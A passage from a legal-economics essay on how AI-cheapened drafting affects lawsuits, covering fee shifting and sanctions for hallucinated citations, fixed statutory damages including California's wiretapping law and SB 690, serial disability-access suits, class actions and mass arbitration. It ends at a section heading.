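Seyedin-Noor (2026), in *A flood at the courthouse door, part three*, suggests broader fee shifting under Rule 68 to discourage the marginal filings that AI makes cheap. Florida's version of the rule already lets a court award lawyers' fees to a defendant who wins outright after the plaintiff refused her offer. Suppose the defendant in the $1,500 dispute has paid a lawyer $600 to answer the claim and would pay $900 more for the rest of the case. She offers $50 to settle. If the plaintiff refuses, he expects to win $150, spends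 $15 on more drafting and has a 90% chance of owing her $900. He would lose $675 on average by continuing, so he should take the $50.

She has then spent $650 instead of an expected $1,650. But he has made $45 from a claim that cost $5 to draft, and he could send the same claim to a hundred people. If he is judgment-proof, he will refuse the $50 and continue with the claim.

### Sanctions as fee shifting by another route

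Courts can make a party pay for misconduct even under the American rule. Rule 11 of the federal rules requires whoever signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, to first make a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. A judge who finds a violation can impose a fine or make the offender pay the other side's fees. Judges can also punish bad faith under their general powers. Some states go further, such as Oregon, where *ORS 20.105* requires a court to award fees against anyone whose claim or defence had no objectively reasonable basis.

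These rules are better targeted than the English rule because they don't penalize an honest plaintiff who loses a close case. But they require more work from the victim. Under Rule 11, she normally has to draft a motion, send it to her opponent and wait 21 days so that he can withdraw the offending paper. If he withdraws it, she usually can't recover her expenses under the rule. Seyedin-Noor notes that sanctions are discretionary and that judges rarely impose them in full.

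Most of the recent sanctions linked to AI concern citations to cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the Paris business school HEC, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about invented material, known as hallucinations. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin, 2026) covers cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It doesn't try to cover every fake citation. It listed 712 cases around the end of 2025, according to Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, and 2,334 by late November 2026.

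Recorded cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings now seem to be falling. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. The recent counts may rise as Charlotin, the researcher, finds more decisions. He credits most of the decline to better AI models and thinks there are not many cases "all things considered".

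A drop in invented citations may not reduce the number of weak claims. A better model can write an equally hopeless complaint with real citations, and the judge has no obvious misconduct to punish. The drop could therefore make sanctions less useful against cheap claims.

Loser-pays countries also have this problem. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected or confirmed British cases of AI hallucinations or fake citations by October. That is about a third of the American rate per person, but different people compiled the two counts using different methods, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of loser-pays.

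Few of these rulings cost anyone much. In October, Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database, 885 involving self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers. Only 158 of the lawyers' entries recorded a sum of money, and the median was $3,000. Self-represented people pay even less often. Strom reported in March that courts had fined at least 24 of them since mid-2023. If self-represented people made up the same share of American entries in March as in October, courts had fined about one in twenty of them.

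Judges have good reasons to be lenient with people who didn't know that a chatbot could invent a case, so a self-represented plaintiff with a weak claim has little to fear from sanctions. The English rule, under which the loser pays the winner's legal costs, would give that plaintiff more to fear.

### What the winners receive

A fine usually goes to the court, so it doesn't compensate the person who paid a lawyer to look up the fake cases. The Oregon Court of Appeals changed its approach in April 2026. In *Williams v. Honl USA*, it ordered a party's lawyers to pay the other side $8,044.25, the cost of responding to the invented authorities. It imposed no fine because this payment compensated the victim and was itself significant. *Oregon Lawyer Ordered To Pay Attorney Fees For Use Of AI* (Perez, 2026) describes the case as the first there to offer fees as an alternative to a fine.

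A federal court imposed the best-known Oregon penalty in a family dispute over a winery, after the plaintiffs' briefs cited 15 cases that don't exist. The judge fined Stephen Brigandi, a San Diego lawyer, $15,500 and made the plaintiffs' lawyers pay $94,704 of the defendants' fees and costs. Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) reports that the local lawyer who had failed to supervise Brigandi had to pay 15% of that. The total was $110,204, divided between the two lawyers, although Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* reports that a court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700.

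The judge explained that a fine alone would not be enough. Oregon's appeals court had set fines of $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation, and he thought a lawyer might decide that the time saved was worth the money. He also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. He believed the lead plaintiff had probably used AI to write the briefs herself, but Rule 11 does not let courts fine clients for bad legal arguments when they have a lawyer.

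Even a practising lawyer did not pay his sanctions promptly. Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) reports that Brigandi had not paid the $15,500 by 12 June 2026, and that the judge ordered him to explain why he should not be held in contempt. In July he asked the court to withdraw the sanctions and said he had never used AI. The plaintiffs have appealed against later rulings in the case.

Collecting from a plaintiff without a lawyer is probably harder, because he has no licence to lose. In June 2023, a court in Clackamas County, Oregon, gave a self-represented man 14 days to pay his opponents' lawyer $2,000 for wilful misconduct. He still had not paid when the court considered the defendants' next motion to dismiss, according to a court order that appears in a 2026 Supreme Court filing. No AI use was reported in that case. Nobody appears to track how often people pay sanctions, so these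 examples can't give a rate.

Arnold & Porter's dispute over web addresses combines most of these problems. The firm sought more than $210,000 and won just over $66,000. The plaintiff, a Chinese national, said he was training five others to use AI to sue the firm's clients. The judge noted that at least two more plaintiffs had sued Verisign, one of those clients, since he threatened further suits.

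If courts always shifted a third of the defendant's bill, as this one roughly did, the 10% claim would still be worth minus $318 to a plaintiff who expected to pay the award. Partial awards could deter weak claims reasonably well. But the defendant in the $1,500 dispute would still be out $1,000 after winning, and a plaintiff who never expected to pay the award would sue her anyway.

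## Do fixed damages make small harms worth suing over?

Fee shifting changes who pays for a lawsuit, and lawmakers can also change what the winner gets. Courts normally award only losses that the victim can prove. A robocall wastes a minute of someone's time, and a woman whose health data reached an advertiser may never be able to show that she lost money. Statutory damages give the victim a sum fixed by law for each violation, with no need to prove a loss. They are also meant to deter companies that would otherwise pay almost nothing for doing a tiny harm to each of a million people.

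### The sums in American law

The table shows the best-known examples. The last two columns give the chance of winning needed for a suit over one violation to break even, ignoring court fees. The calculation uses the lowest fixed sum, except for debt collection, where it uses the $1,000 maximum.

| Wrong | Fixed award | Break-even with a $1,500 lawyer | Break-even with $20 of AI drafting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
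| Illegal robocall | $500 a call, up to $1,500 if deliberate | Over 100% | 4% |
| Abusive debt collection | Up to $1,000 a lawsuit | Over 100% | 2% |
| Taking fingerprints or face scans without consent (Illinois) | $1,000, or $5,000 if reckless or deliberate | Over 100% | 2% |
| Copyright infringement | $750 to $30,000 a work, up to $150,000 if deliberate | Over 100% | 2.7% |
| Wiretapping (California) | $5,000 a violation | 30% | 0.4% |

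Where the figure is over 100%, even a plaintiff certain to win would lose money by hiring a lawyer. The Illinois and debt collection laws address this by making a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyer, and judges may order the same in copyright cases. The robocall law has no such rule, so suing is usually worthwhile only over several calls or in small claims court. The $150,000 proposed in the DEFIANCE Act would make hiring a lawyer worthwhile even at poor odds of winning.

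### How large the award has to be

A lawsuit is worth bringing only if the award is larger than the cost divided by the chance of winning. A plaintiff with a 90% chance and a $1,500 lawyer needs more than $1,667. A plaintiff with a 10% chance who drafts his papers with AI for $20 needs only more than $200. If the law fixes the award at $1,667 so that the strong claim can go ahead, the weak claim makes an average profit of $147.

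A fixed award can separate strong claims from weak ones when both plaintiffs pay about the same. If each paid a lawyer $1,500, any award between $1,667 and $15,000 would make only the strong claim worth filing. If each spent $20 on AI, the range would be about $22 to $200. No fixed award can do this once the honest plaintiff's costs are more than nine times the other's, because her chance of winning is only nine times as high, and here her costs are 75 times the other plaintiff's.

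### Wiretapping claims against ordinary websites

The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) was passed in 1967 to stop people from secretly tapping telephones. A victim can claim $5,000 per violation or three times her actual loss, whichever is more, even if she lost nothing. In 2015 the state added rules on pen registers, devices that record which numbers a phone dials but not what anyone says. According to *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill to reform the Act, lawmakers wanted to tell police and judges when a court order was needed and gave little thought to websites.

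Many websites contain software from companies such as Google and Meta that measures traffic or helps sell advertisements. The software sends those companies each visitor's IP address, the number that identifies their internet connection. The 2015 law defines a pen register as a "device or process" that records addressing information. Plaintiffs argue that the software is such a process and that the website's owner installed it without a court order.

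Finding a target takes a few minutes. The claimant, who doesn't have to be a customer, visits a site, uses the browser's built-in tools to see which outside companies receive data, and sends the owner a letter demanding money, sometimes with a draft lawsuit attached. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, the business group that sponsored the reform bill, says the number of lawsuits rose from about 600 in early 2025 to 4,000 about 18 months later, in addition to tens of thousands of demand letters. It also says a solo lawyer in Los Angeles targeted about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento, and that the plaintiff in every case was another lawyer. These figures come from an advocacy group, but Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690* (2026) notes that the lawsuit count leaves out thousands of arbitrations.

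*How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage against California privacy law* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a small solar panel business that was sued for more than $35,000 in May. "You instantly feel like you've done something terribly wrong," Gytahnna Loffgren, whose family runs the business, told the news site CalMatters. At $5,000 per violation, seven violations add up to $35,000.

Nobody publishes what businesses pay. The blog post *California businesses face surge in website tracking lawsuits* says letters often ask for $15,000 to $40,000, while the state senator who wrote the bill, Anna Caballero, described targets who "could afford to settle for a couple thousand dollars". Both could be right, since the higher figure is the asking price. If a business has an even chance of losing $5,000 over one violation and its lawyer charges $1,500, fighting costs it $4,000 on average. With seven violations,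 fighting costs $19,000. If the plaintiff's chance of winning is only 10%, those costs fall to $2,000 and $5,000. The number of visits the plaintiff can count as violations and the court he chooses therefore matter more than the price of the defence.

### Self-represented filers

A law firm that wants to bring many of these claims has to find clients. *Privacy Lawsuits and Demands* (2026), by ZwillGen, a firm that advises companies on privacy, notes that a person suing for himself doesn't need to, and can copy a legal theory that lawyers have already worked out.

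Its main example is a man who has sent thousands of demand letters over about a year and a half. Fisher Phillips' *Businesses Fight Back Against Vivek Shah's Privacy Demand Letter Spree* identifies him as Vivek Shah (not the Shah of Shah and Levy) and says more than 100 of the firm's clients have received his letters. In his earlier claims, he typed words such as his first name into a site's search box and argued that the site had let Google Analytics intercept them. ZwillGen infers that he uses AI because his papers are so similar and because he once answered a motion with 12 pages of legal argument in less than 24 hours. Similar letters could come from a template, but a tailored brief written that quickly is harder to explain without AI.

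In July 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles declared him a vexatious litigant, meaning someone who repeatedly brings baseless cases. Duane Morris' *Central District of California Declares Serial CIPA Plaintiff a Vexatious Litigant* (2026) reports that the judge counted at least 29 proceedings since 2021, all but one without a lawyer. The only money he had won in them was a $3,000 arbitration award against Citibank. He now needs permission to file new privacy cases in that district, but the order doesn't cover state courts, other federal districts or arbitration. He has appealed, according to Mohamed and Curran.

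The $3,000 does not include any money from private settlements prompted by the letters. If 2,000 letters went out and one recipient in 100 paid $2,000, the settlements would bring in $40,000.

Arbitration puts more pressure on companies, because those that require it in their terms usually have to pay most of the arbitrator's fees. Pashion Footwear won its arbitration against Shah in May 2026, but only after a lot of written argument, and three days later he asked a court to overturn the result.

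### What the courts have decided

Federal judges in California almost all accept that tracking software can be a pen register. They mostly follow *Greenley v. Kochava* (2023), which involved a data broker whose code in other companies' phone apps secretly collected people's locations. Later rulings extended the reasoning to ordinary websites. But state trial judges have mostly thrown the claims out. One wrote that the plaintiff was describing "what happens every time any user accesses any website".

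A plaintiff therefore has to choose between state courts, which mostly reject the theory, and federal courts, which accept it but require him to show a real injury. In May 2026 a federal judge dismissed one of Shah's wiretapping suits because searching for "jobs no background check" didn't reveal anything private about him. Other federal judges have found that being tracked across repeated visits is enough of an injury.

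The California Court of Appeal has taken up the main dispute in *Variety Media, LLC v. Superior Court*. Fenwick explains that the court's tentative ruling of August 2026 would apply the pen register law to the internet but reject claims based on an IP address alone, because a pen register records whom someone is contacting, while an IP address shows who is making contact. The plaintiff could try again with stronger facts. The final opinion was due by late November.

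### SB 690

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the reform bill, SB 690, on 30 September 2026. From 1 January 2027, only the state attorney general can bring a pen register claim against a private business over a website or app. The law also ends private claims in pending cases filed since the start of 2025. Caballero's original version would have exempted nearly all commercial tracking from the whole Act, and privacy groups strongly opposed it.

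The law does not make the tracking legal, as WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) stresses, but the attorney general has had the power to enforce these rules for a decade and has not used it against websites. He can also use California's general privacy law, but that mainly covers companies with over $25 million in revenue or data on at least 100,000 people. In practice, almost nobody will enforce the pen register rules against a small site.

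Newsom said he wanted to protect small businesses, but Rijo (2026), in *Newsom bans one kind of private web tracking lawsuit*, points out that the law covers businesses of any size. Ortiz reports that Meta, Amazon, Google and X backed the bill, and that opponents fear its retroactive part will end major cases against large technology companies. The committee thought individuals would lose little, because they can still sue over secret surveillance under other laws. That seems right for a claim that involves only an IP address.

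The law may not reduce the number of demands. *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (Pan, Kiefer and Landis, 2026) reports that plaintiffs' firms had already begun moving to the 1967 wiretapping section, which still carries the $5,000 award. Under that section, they have to show that an outside company captured the contents of a message in transit. Others are suing sites that track visitors even after they refuse tracking in a cookie banner. Most of those claims have survived early motions, and a visitor who clicked "reject" has a fair complaint.

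Some of the wiretapping claims are serious. Users of Flo, an app for tracking periods and pregnancy, alleged that it had promised to keep their health information private and then passed it to Meta through Meta's software. A jury found that Meta had intentionally eavesdropped on or recorded them without consent. Fixed awards are meant for cases like this, where the women could not easily put a price on the harm. But the total can become enormous when a court adds up the awards for a whole class. *Explaining all-party consent* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of a proposed $1.1 billion judgment against Meta.

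### Serial disability-access suits

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires shops, hotels and other businesses open to the public to remove barriers to disabled customers. A private plaintiff who sues under it can win her lawyer's fees and an order to fix the barrier, but no money for herself. Some states also let her collect damages, which in California are at least $4,000 per offence.

The resulting suits resemble the CIPA wave but began much earlier. Koya, writing in the *University of Cincinnati Law Review* in 2026, cites a count of 103,172 suits between 2009 and 2023 from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. People who file at least eight a year brought more than 80% of them. Settlements average $10,000 to $25,000, according to a company that sells accessibility services. Seyfarth Shaw reports that suits filed without lawyers rose 40% in 2025, and it thinks most of the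 self-represented opponents it meets use AI.

The 80% figure measures repetition, not abuse. Whether a doorway is too narrow for a wheelchair doesn't depend on how many suits the plaintiff has filed. In 2025 the accessibility group WebAIM scanned the home pages of a million popular websites and found detectable accessibility failures on about 95%, though many were minor, such as faint text. A business that has left a barrier in place isn't in the right, so a suit over it is not an attack in the sense used here, even if the plaintiff mainly wants the money.

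Deborah Laufer's suits show how hard it can be to decide who should be able to sue. She sued hundreds of hotels whose websites did not say whether they had rooms for disabled guests. Federal rules require hotels to describe such rooms, but she had no plans to stay at any of the hotels. She dropped her claims before the Supreme Court ruled on *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* in 2023, and the Court dismissed the case without deciding whether she could sue. Justice Thomas would have held that she couldn't. He contrasted her with testers in housing cases. In one case, a landlord's agent told a Black tester that there were no vacancies but told a white tester that there were. The Black tester had no plan to rent, but the law gave her a right to a truthful answer.

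Koya worries that a flood of copied, AI-generated complaints will make judges more suspicious of everyone who brings these cases, including people who really couldn't get through the door.

### Ways to repair fixed awards

Illinois capped damages under its biometric law in 2024 by limiting each person to one award for repeated scans of the same kind. The year before, its supreme court had ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a company breaks the law each time it scans a worker's finger without consent. Under that ruling, a worker who scanned in and out on 250 days a year could claim $500,000 for one year, and White Castle estimated that it might owe 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. The cap would bring the minimum for 9,500 people down to $9.5 million.

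Honest victims lose fairly little from a cap of one award per person. Someone scanned for ten years gets the same as a temp scanned for a day, but her claim is still worth bringing because the company pays her lawyer if she wins. The cap also does little to deter weak claims, since a 10% chance of $1,000 is still worth $80 on average after $20 of drafting. It mainly makes demands less threatening, since a $35,000 wiretapping claim would shrink to $5,000 if limited to one award.

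In 2012 California cut the minimum award in disability-access cases from $4,000 to as little as $1,000 for some businesses that correct an unintended violation within 60 days. Claims Journal (2012) reported that the law also banned letters demanding that a business pay to avoid a suit over a possible violation. Lawyers for honest customers can't settle by letter either, so those customers have to sue.

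A repair period suits access barriers, because most disabled customers want the ramp built. Cheap AI-drafted notices would then work as a kind of free inspection. A repair period suits privacy much less well, because a company can delete its tracking code in an afternoon but can't get back the health data it has already sent out. If making the repair in time removed the award altogether, a business could also ignore the law until the first letter arrived and pay nothing, and the customers it had already turned away would get no compensation.

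In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people suing for damages in federal court must prove real harm. The credit bureau TransUnion had compared customers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers and marked the matches. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell to him. He won a class action for 8,185 people, but the Court ruled, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to someone else could recover damages. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the company had seen the false alerts in their files.

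Those people lost their award because they couldn't show harm, though fixed damages were supposed to spare them from having to. The committee that studied SB 690 made the same objection, since identity theft or embarrassment often comes long after the violation and is hard to trace back to it. The requirement to show harm does stop some professional visitors, such as Shah in the job-search case. But a plaintiff willing to invent an injury can often get past a motion to dismiss, and a chatbot can help him describe the injury. State courts don't have to follow the ruling, and Koya notes that disability-access plaintiffs have been moving there to avoid the federal standard.

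The formula implies that awards should fall as filing gets cheaper, though no American law seems to do this. When both sides draft with AI for $20, a $100 award makes a claim with a 90% chance of winning worth $70 and one with a 10% chance worth minus $10. But if the honest plaintiff also loses $150 in pay for a day spent on the case, she needs an award of $189 to break even, barely below the $200 above which the weak claim becomes profitable. If she still needs a $1,500 lawyer, a $100 award is far too small to make suing worthwhile.

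A lower award also deters less unless more people sue. Suppose one robocall recipient in 1,000 sues and wins $500. Each call then costs the caller 50 cents on average in awards, far more than the call costs to make. A $50 award would lower that average to 5 cents, unless AI led ten times as many people to sue. That might happen with robocalls, which people notice. It is much less likely when an employer quietly passes a worker's fingerprint to another company, so a lower award there would mostly help the employer.

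Combining a small award with one-way fee shifting avoids much of this problem. If a losing defendant pays the winner's lawyer, the plaintiff with a 90% chance of winning has a 10% risk of a $1,500 bill, so she needs an award of $167 to break even instead of $1,667. At $167, the weak claim loses about $3 on average, and more if there is a filing fee that only winners get back. That margin is small, and the plaintiff with the strong claim still has to find a lawyer who will take a $167 case and rely on the other side for payment.

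## Can many small claims be joined into one?

Lawmakers can make a small harm worth suing over by setting a large award for it. A class action instead lowers the cost per claim by letting one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. The result binds every class member who doesn't opt out.

Suppose a company wrongly charges 10,000 customers $30 each. A customer with a 90% chance of winning can expect to recover $27 on average, far less than the $1,500 a lawyer would charge. Using AI to draft the claim for $20 and paying California's $30 small claims fee would reduce her cost to $50. Even if she gets the fee back when she wins, she gains only $4 on average, and she has to take time off for the hearing. Together, the customers have $300,000 at stake. If lawyers spend $50,000 worth of time on a joint case and the court lets them keep a third of the award, a common share,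 they earn $100,000 by winning and each customer gets $20.

Those lawyers need a 50% chance of winning to break even, so they would turn down a claim with a 10% chance unless they expected the company to settle. AI could lower that break-even point by cutting their hours. But federal courts generally don't let someone without a lawyer represent a class, so people who draft their own complaints with a chatbot usually can't bring them as class actions.

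### What a judge has to find

A judge has to certify the class before the case can go ahead for everyone. The FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) lists the tests in Rule 23 of the federal court rules. The class must be too large for every member to join by name. The members must share a question of law or fact, and the people who sue must have claims typical of the class and be able to protect the other members' interests. In a suit for money, the judge must also find that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action is better than the alternatives.

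The table gives a rough idea of how some AI-related harms would fare.

| Harm | Question everyone shares | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI company copies pirated books | Was the copying legal? | Who owns the rights to each book |
| An app passes users' health data to an advertiser | Did the app have consent? | Proof of harm to each user, in federal court |
| An insurer uses an algorithm to refuse care | Did the policy promise that a clinician would decide? | Whether each patient needed the care |
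| A chatbot makes false accusations against many people | Was the company careless? | Each accusation and its effects are different |
| Thousands of users make sexual deepfakes | Only the toolmaker's own conduct | Each victim has a different attacker |
| Anonymous groups run investment scams | Usually none | Nobody to sue |

Class actions suit harms that one company causes through one practice. The clearest example is the book case, in which Anthropic, maker of the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic $1.5B Settlement*, puts the payment at about $3,000 per work, which implies around half a million works. The ownership problem didn't prevent the settlement, but it has delayed some of the money. In September 2026 authors learned that publishers and literary agents were claiming a share of the payments, and had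 about 30 days to object.

Merchants who accused Visa and Mastercard of overcharging for card payments also share a complaint. In June 2026 a judge gave preliminary approval to a revised settlement that Duane Morris (2026) lists at $34 billion.

### How arbitration clauses closed this route

Many companies use their contracts to avoid class actions. Vincent and Liza Concepcion signed up with AT&T after seeing an advertisement for free phones, and AT&T charged them $30.22 in sales tax, according to Quimbee's *AT&T Mobility, LLC v. Concepcion*. Their complaint became part of a class action. But the contract sent every dispute to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge, and let customers bring claims only in their "individual capacity" (quoted in U.S. Supreme Court, 2011).

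California's courts had refused to enforce many such bans on class actions when the sums were small. In April 2011 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides California's rule (SCOTUSblog's *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*). Justice Scalia argued for the majority that class arbitration would be slower, more formal and too risky for companies, which have almost no right to appeal an arbitrator's decision. He also thought the Concepcions' claim was likely to be resolved, because AT&T had promised to pay the costs of any arbitration that wasn't frivolous, and to pay at least $7,500 to a customer who won more than its last offer.

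Justice Breyer replied in dissent that no sensible lawyer would take on a $30.22 claim, so the real alternative to a class action was no claims at all. Both points can be true. A customer who complained could expect a refund from AT&T, because a refund cost the company far less than arbitration. But if five out of 10,000 customers complained, AT&T would refund about $150 and keep the rest of the roughly $300,000 it had charged all 10,000.

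Some workers and customers can still sue as a class. In 2026 a unanimous Supreme Court held that drivers who delivered baked goods from a warehouse to local shops were exempt from the Federal Arbitration Act, even though they never left their state. The drivers had brought a class action over wages (College of Commercial Arbitrators, *Feliu Case Summaries June 2026*, 2026). In January the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce an arbitration agreement that the staffing company TEKsystems had introduced during a class action against it (Long, 2026).

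### Thousands of demands at once

Courts were more willing to enforce arbitration clauses because the company usually pays most of the fees. Plaintiffs' lawyers eventually saw that filing thousands of individual claims, now called mass arbitration, would produce thousands of fees. *Forces of Law 2026* (2025), by Goodwin, a law firm that defends companies, says that online advertising and automated forms let a plaintiffs' firm sign up 10,000 claimants in a week without checking their claims, and that generative AI now helps too.

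In August and September 2019, one law firm filed 6,250 demands against the delivery company DoorDash with the American Arbitration Association (AAA), on behalf of couriers who said they should have been treated as employees. For each demand, the AAA charged the courier $300 and the company $1,900. The couriers paid over $1.2 million. DoorDash owed nearly $12 million but refused to pay, saying the filings had significant deficiencies, and the AAA closed the cases.

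In *Abernathy v. DoorDash* (2020), couriers asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to make DoorDash arbitrate with them. Judge William Alsup ordered DoorDash to arbitrate with the 5,010 couriers who had sworn that they had accepted its arbitration agreement. He refused to order this for another 869 couriers whose statements didn't show that they had accepted it. He also ruled that the couriers' law firm would have to repay DoorDash's costs if the firm had overstated its authority to act for them.

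DoorDash had meanwhile tried to settle with its couriers through a class action in state court, although its contract with them banned class actions. The proposed settlement required couriers to sign in ink to opt out. DoorDash had also begun moving couriers to a different arbitration body, after its lawyers commented on drafts of that body's new rules for mass claims. "This hypocrisy will not be blessed," Alsup wrote.

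DoorDash's couriers may well have had good claims, but the fees would have put pressure on the company even if the claims had been weak. If a courier has a 90% chance of winning $1,500 and the company pays a $1,900 fee, the company can expect to lose $3,250, not counting its own lawyers. If he has a 10% chance, it can expect to lose $2,050. The weaker claim is therefore worth nearly two-thirds as much in a settlement, although it is only a ninth as likely to succeed.

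Customers of Uber's food delivery service filed about 31,500 similar arbitration demands, complaining that Uber had waived delivery fees for orders from Black-owned restaurants, according to the New York Appellate Division's *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. American Arbitration Association, Inc.* (2022). The American Arbitration Association billed Uber more than $91 million, or about $2,900 a claim, and the court refused to stop further bills (Holland & Knight's *Uber Loses Appeal Challenging $91 Million in Mass Arbitration Fees* (2022)).

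Some demands may not come from real customers. The game company Sega received 19,541 demands in April 2024 over how it targeted its advertising, and JAMS, the AAA's main rival, billed it $39 million. O'Melveny's *Mass Arbitrations in 2025* (2026) reports that Sega called many of the demands duplicates or plain fraud and sued both JAMS and the law firm. The Institute for Legal Reform (2025), part of the US Chamber of Commerce, alleges that law firms have filed for people who were fictitious, dead or unaware of the claim. The institute lobbies for business and has chosen its examples accordingly, but the case of the 869 DoorDash couriers shows that a firm can file before it has the evidence.

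### Lower fees and refusals to pay

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) now charges much less at the start of a mass arbitration. Under its *Consumer Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2026), which applies to 25 or more similar demands, the claimants together pay $3,125 and the company pays $8,125. These fees cover a "process arbitrator", who settles preliminary questions such as whether the claimants have met the filing requirements. Fees for each case are due only if the claims go further. For 6,250 consumer claims, the company would then owe $1 million, and about $7.6 million if every claim reached a hearing. It would also pay the arbitrators $300 an hour.

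A company can therefore have a defective filing thrown out for thousands of dollars instead of millions. It is also under less pressure to settle sound claims early, though fighting all of them would still be expensive.

In May 2024 JAMS introduced its *Mass Arbitration Procedures and Guidelines* for groups of 75 or more claims. They apply only if both sides have agreed to them. The claimants' lawyer must swear that the details are correct, and an administrator can group the claims into batches. Under its ordinary rules, JAMS combined over 100,000 claims against the streaming company Starz into one arbitration, which avoided more than $12 million in filing fees. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to order separate arbitrations for those claims.

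Companies have also written batching into their contracts. Courts tend to accept clauses that process batches at the same time and pause the deadline for suing, and to reject those that leave most people waiting. If a clause allowed ten cases every six months, the last of 5,000 claimants would wait 250 years. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce one arbitration provider's mass-claims procedure, though later rulings have upheld those of two others, JAMS and the AAA, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Managing Mass Arbitration Risk* (2026).

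A company can also refuse to pay the arbitration fees. When 35,651 consumers brought privacy claims against Samsung, it declined to pay $4,125,000 in fees, and the consumers declined to advance the money. Inside Class Actions (2024) reports that the Seventh Circuit reversed an order requiring Samsung to pay. In September 2025 the Second Circuit ruled similarly for X, formerly Twitter, because it considered the fee dispute a matter for the arbitrator. These rulings seriously weaken mass arbitration in federal court. However, the AAA may decline future consumer cases involving a company that refuses to pay, and claimants may be able to go to court instead. California law treats late payment as a breach of the arbitration agreement, but since August 2025 the state's supreme court has excused delays that weren't wilful, fraudulent or grossly negligent.

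### Mass arbitration in 2026

Claimants filed about 105,000 demands in mass arbitrations with the American Arbitration Association in 2025, down from roughly 280,000 in 2024, according to its *Mass Arbitration in Transition* (2026). The number of separate mass arbitrations fell only from 92 to 88, so most of the drop came from smaller groups of claimants. One large filing can change the total by tens of thousands of demands.

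Of the 6,360 consumer cases that closed after the first stage, 72% settled, 21% ended when the claimant withdrew, and arbitrators decided fewer than 1%. Nearly all the settlements came before an arbitrator was appointed. Consumers who won an award in 2024 received $10,131 on average, according to the National Law Review's *2025 Mass Arbitration Year in Review* (2025). That average doesn't help much in judging the other claims, because so few cases reached a decision.

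Some companies have dropped their arbitration clauses. In March 2026 a judge declined to send 5,628 video-privacy claims against Major League Baseball's media company to arbitration, because the claimants hadn't shown that the company's old clause survived a 2024 change to its terms (Bloomberg Law's *MLB Beats Mass-Arbitration Effort by Video-Privacy Claimants* (2026)). Valve, which runs the Steam game store, also changed its terms to send disputes to court, but in May a judge refused its request to block hundreds of gamers' arbitrations (Riley's *Valve Can't Press Pause On Steam Gamers' Arbitrations* (2026)). Without an arbitration clause, customers can try to bring a class action again.

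AI makes each demand cheaper to prepare. Sean West and Stephen Heitkamp, who founded a risk management company, predict platforms on which people could file a complaint with a few clicks, which they call "litigation-as-a-service" (Legal Dive). So far, most of the known services work for law firms. Bridge Legal sells AI tools to around 100 firms that bring mass injury claims, and its founder says the tools also find unqualified claimants early (Bloomberg Government, *AI Is Disrupting Mass Torts With the Promise of Lower Costs*).

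People can also bring claims without a law firm. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), which defends companies, reports that individuals are sending self-drafted demands straight to arbitrators. This could undo some of the fee reform, because the AAA's reduced fees apply only where the claimants' representation is "consistent or coordinated". If 1,000 people each used a chatbot on their own, their claims might not qualify. The company could then owe the ordinary fee in every case, which the National Law Review says can reach a couple of thousand dollars.

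AI could also lower the cost of deciding cases. The AAA has launched an "AI Arbitrator" for low-value construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. Lawyers doubt that courts would enforce an award that no human had approved, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*.

### How much reaches the victims

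A class action can make a company pay even when few of its customers receive money. The FTC obtained records of 149 settlements from seven large settlement administrators, the companies that notify and pay class members. Where people had to file a claim, a median of 9% did so. The average weighted by the number of people notified was 4%, because the largest settlements had lower claim rates. An earlier study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found a median of 8%. Requiring documents cut the rate by nearly 90%, according to JD Supra.

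About 10% of people filed a claim after receiving a packet with a form, compared with 6% after a postcard and 3% after an email. Larger payments did not lead to a statistically significant increase in claims. In a separate online experiment, fewer than half of the participants understood that a settlement email was about a settlement or refund and was not an advertisement. Many people probably delete these notices for the same reasons they delete scams.

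People are much more likely to cash a check than to file a claim. When the FTC mails refund checks to known customers, 67% cash them. Public Citizen, a consumer group, therefore wants settlements to pay people without a claim form wherever possible. In the $30 example, $200,000 remains after the lawyers take their third. If the company has everyone's address and 67% cash a $20 check, 6,700 customers share $134,000. If customers have to file claims and 9% do, only 900 get anything. Depending on the settlement, the rest of the money may go back to the company, to charity or to those 900.

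The company's records decide which method is possible. A phone company knows whom it overcharged, but a manufacturer that sells through shops usually doesn't.

### False claims from software

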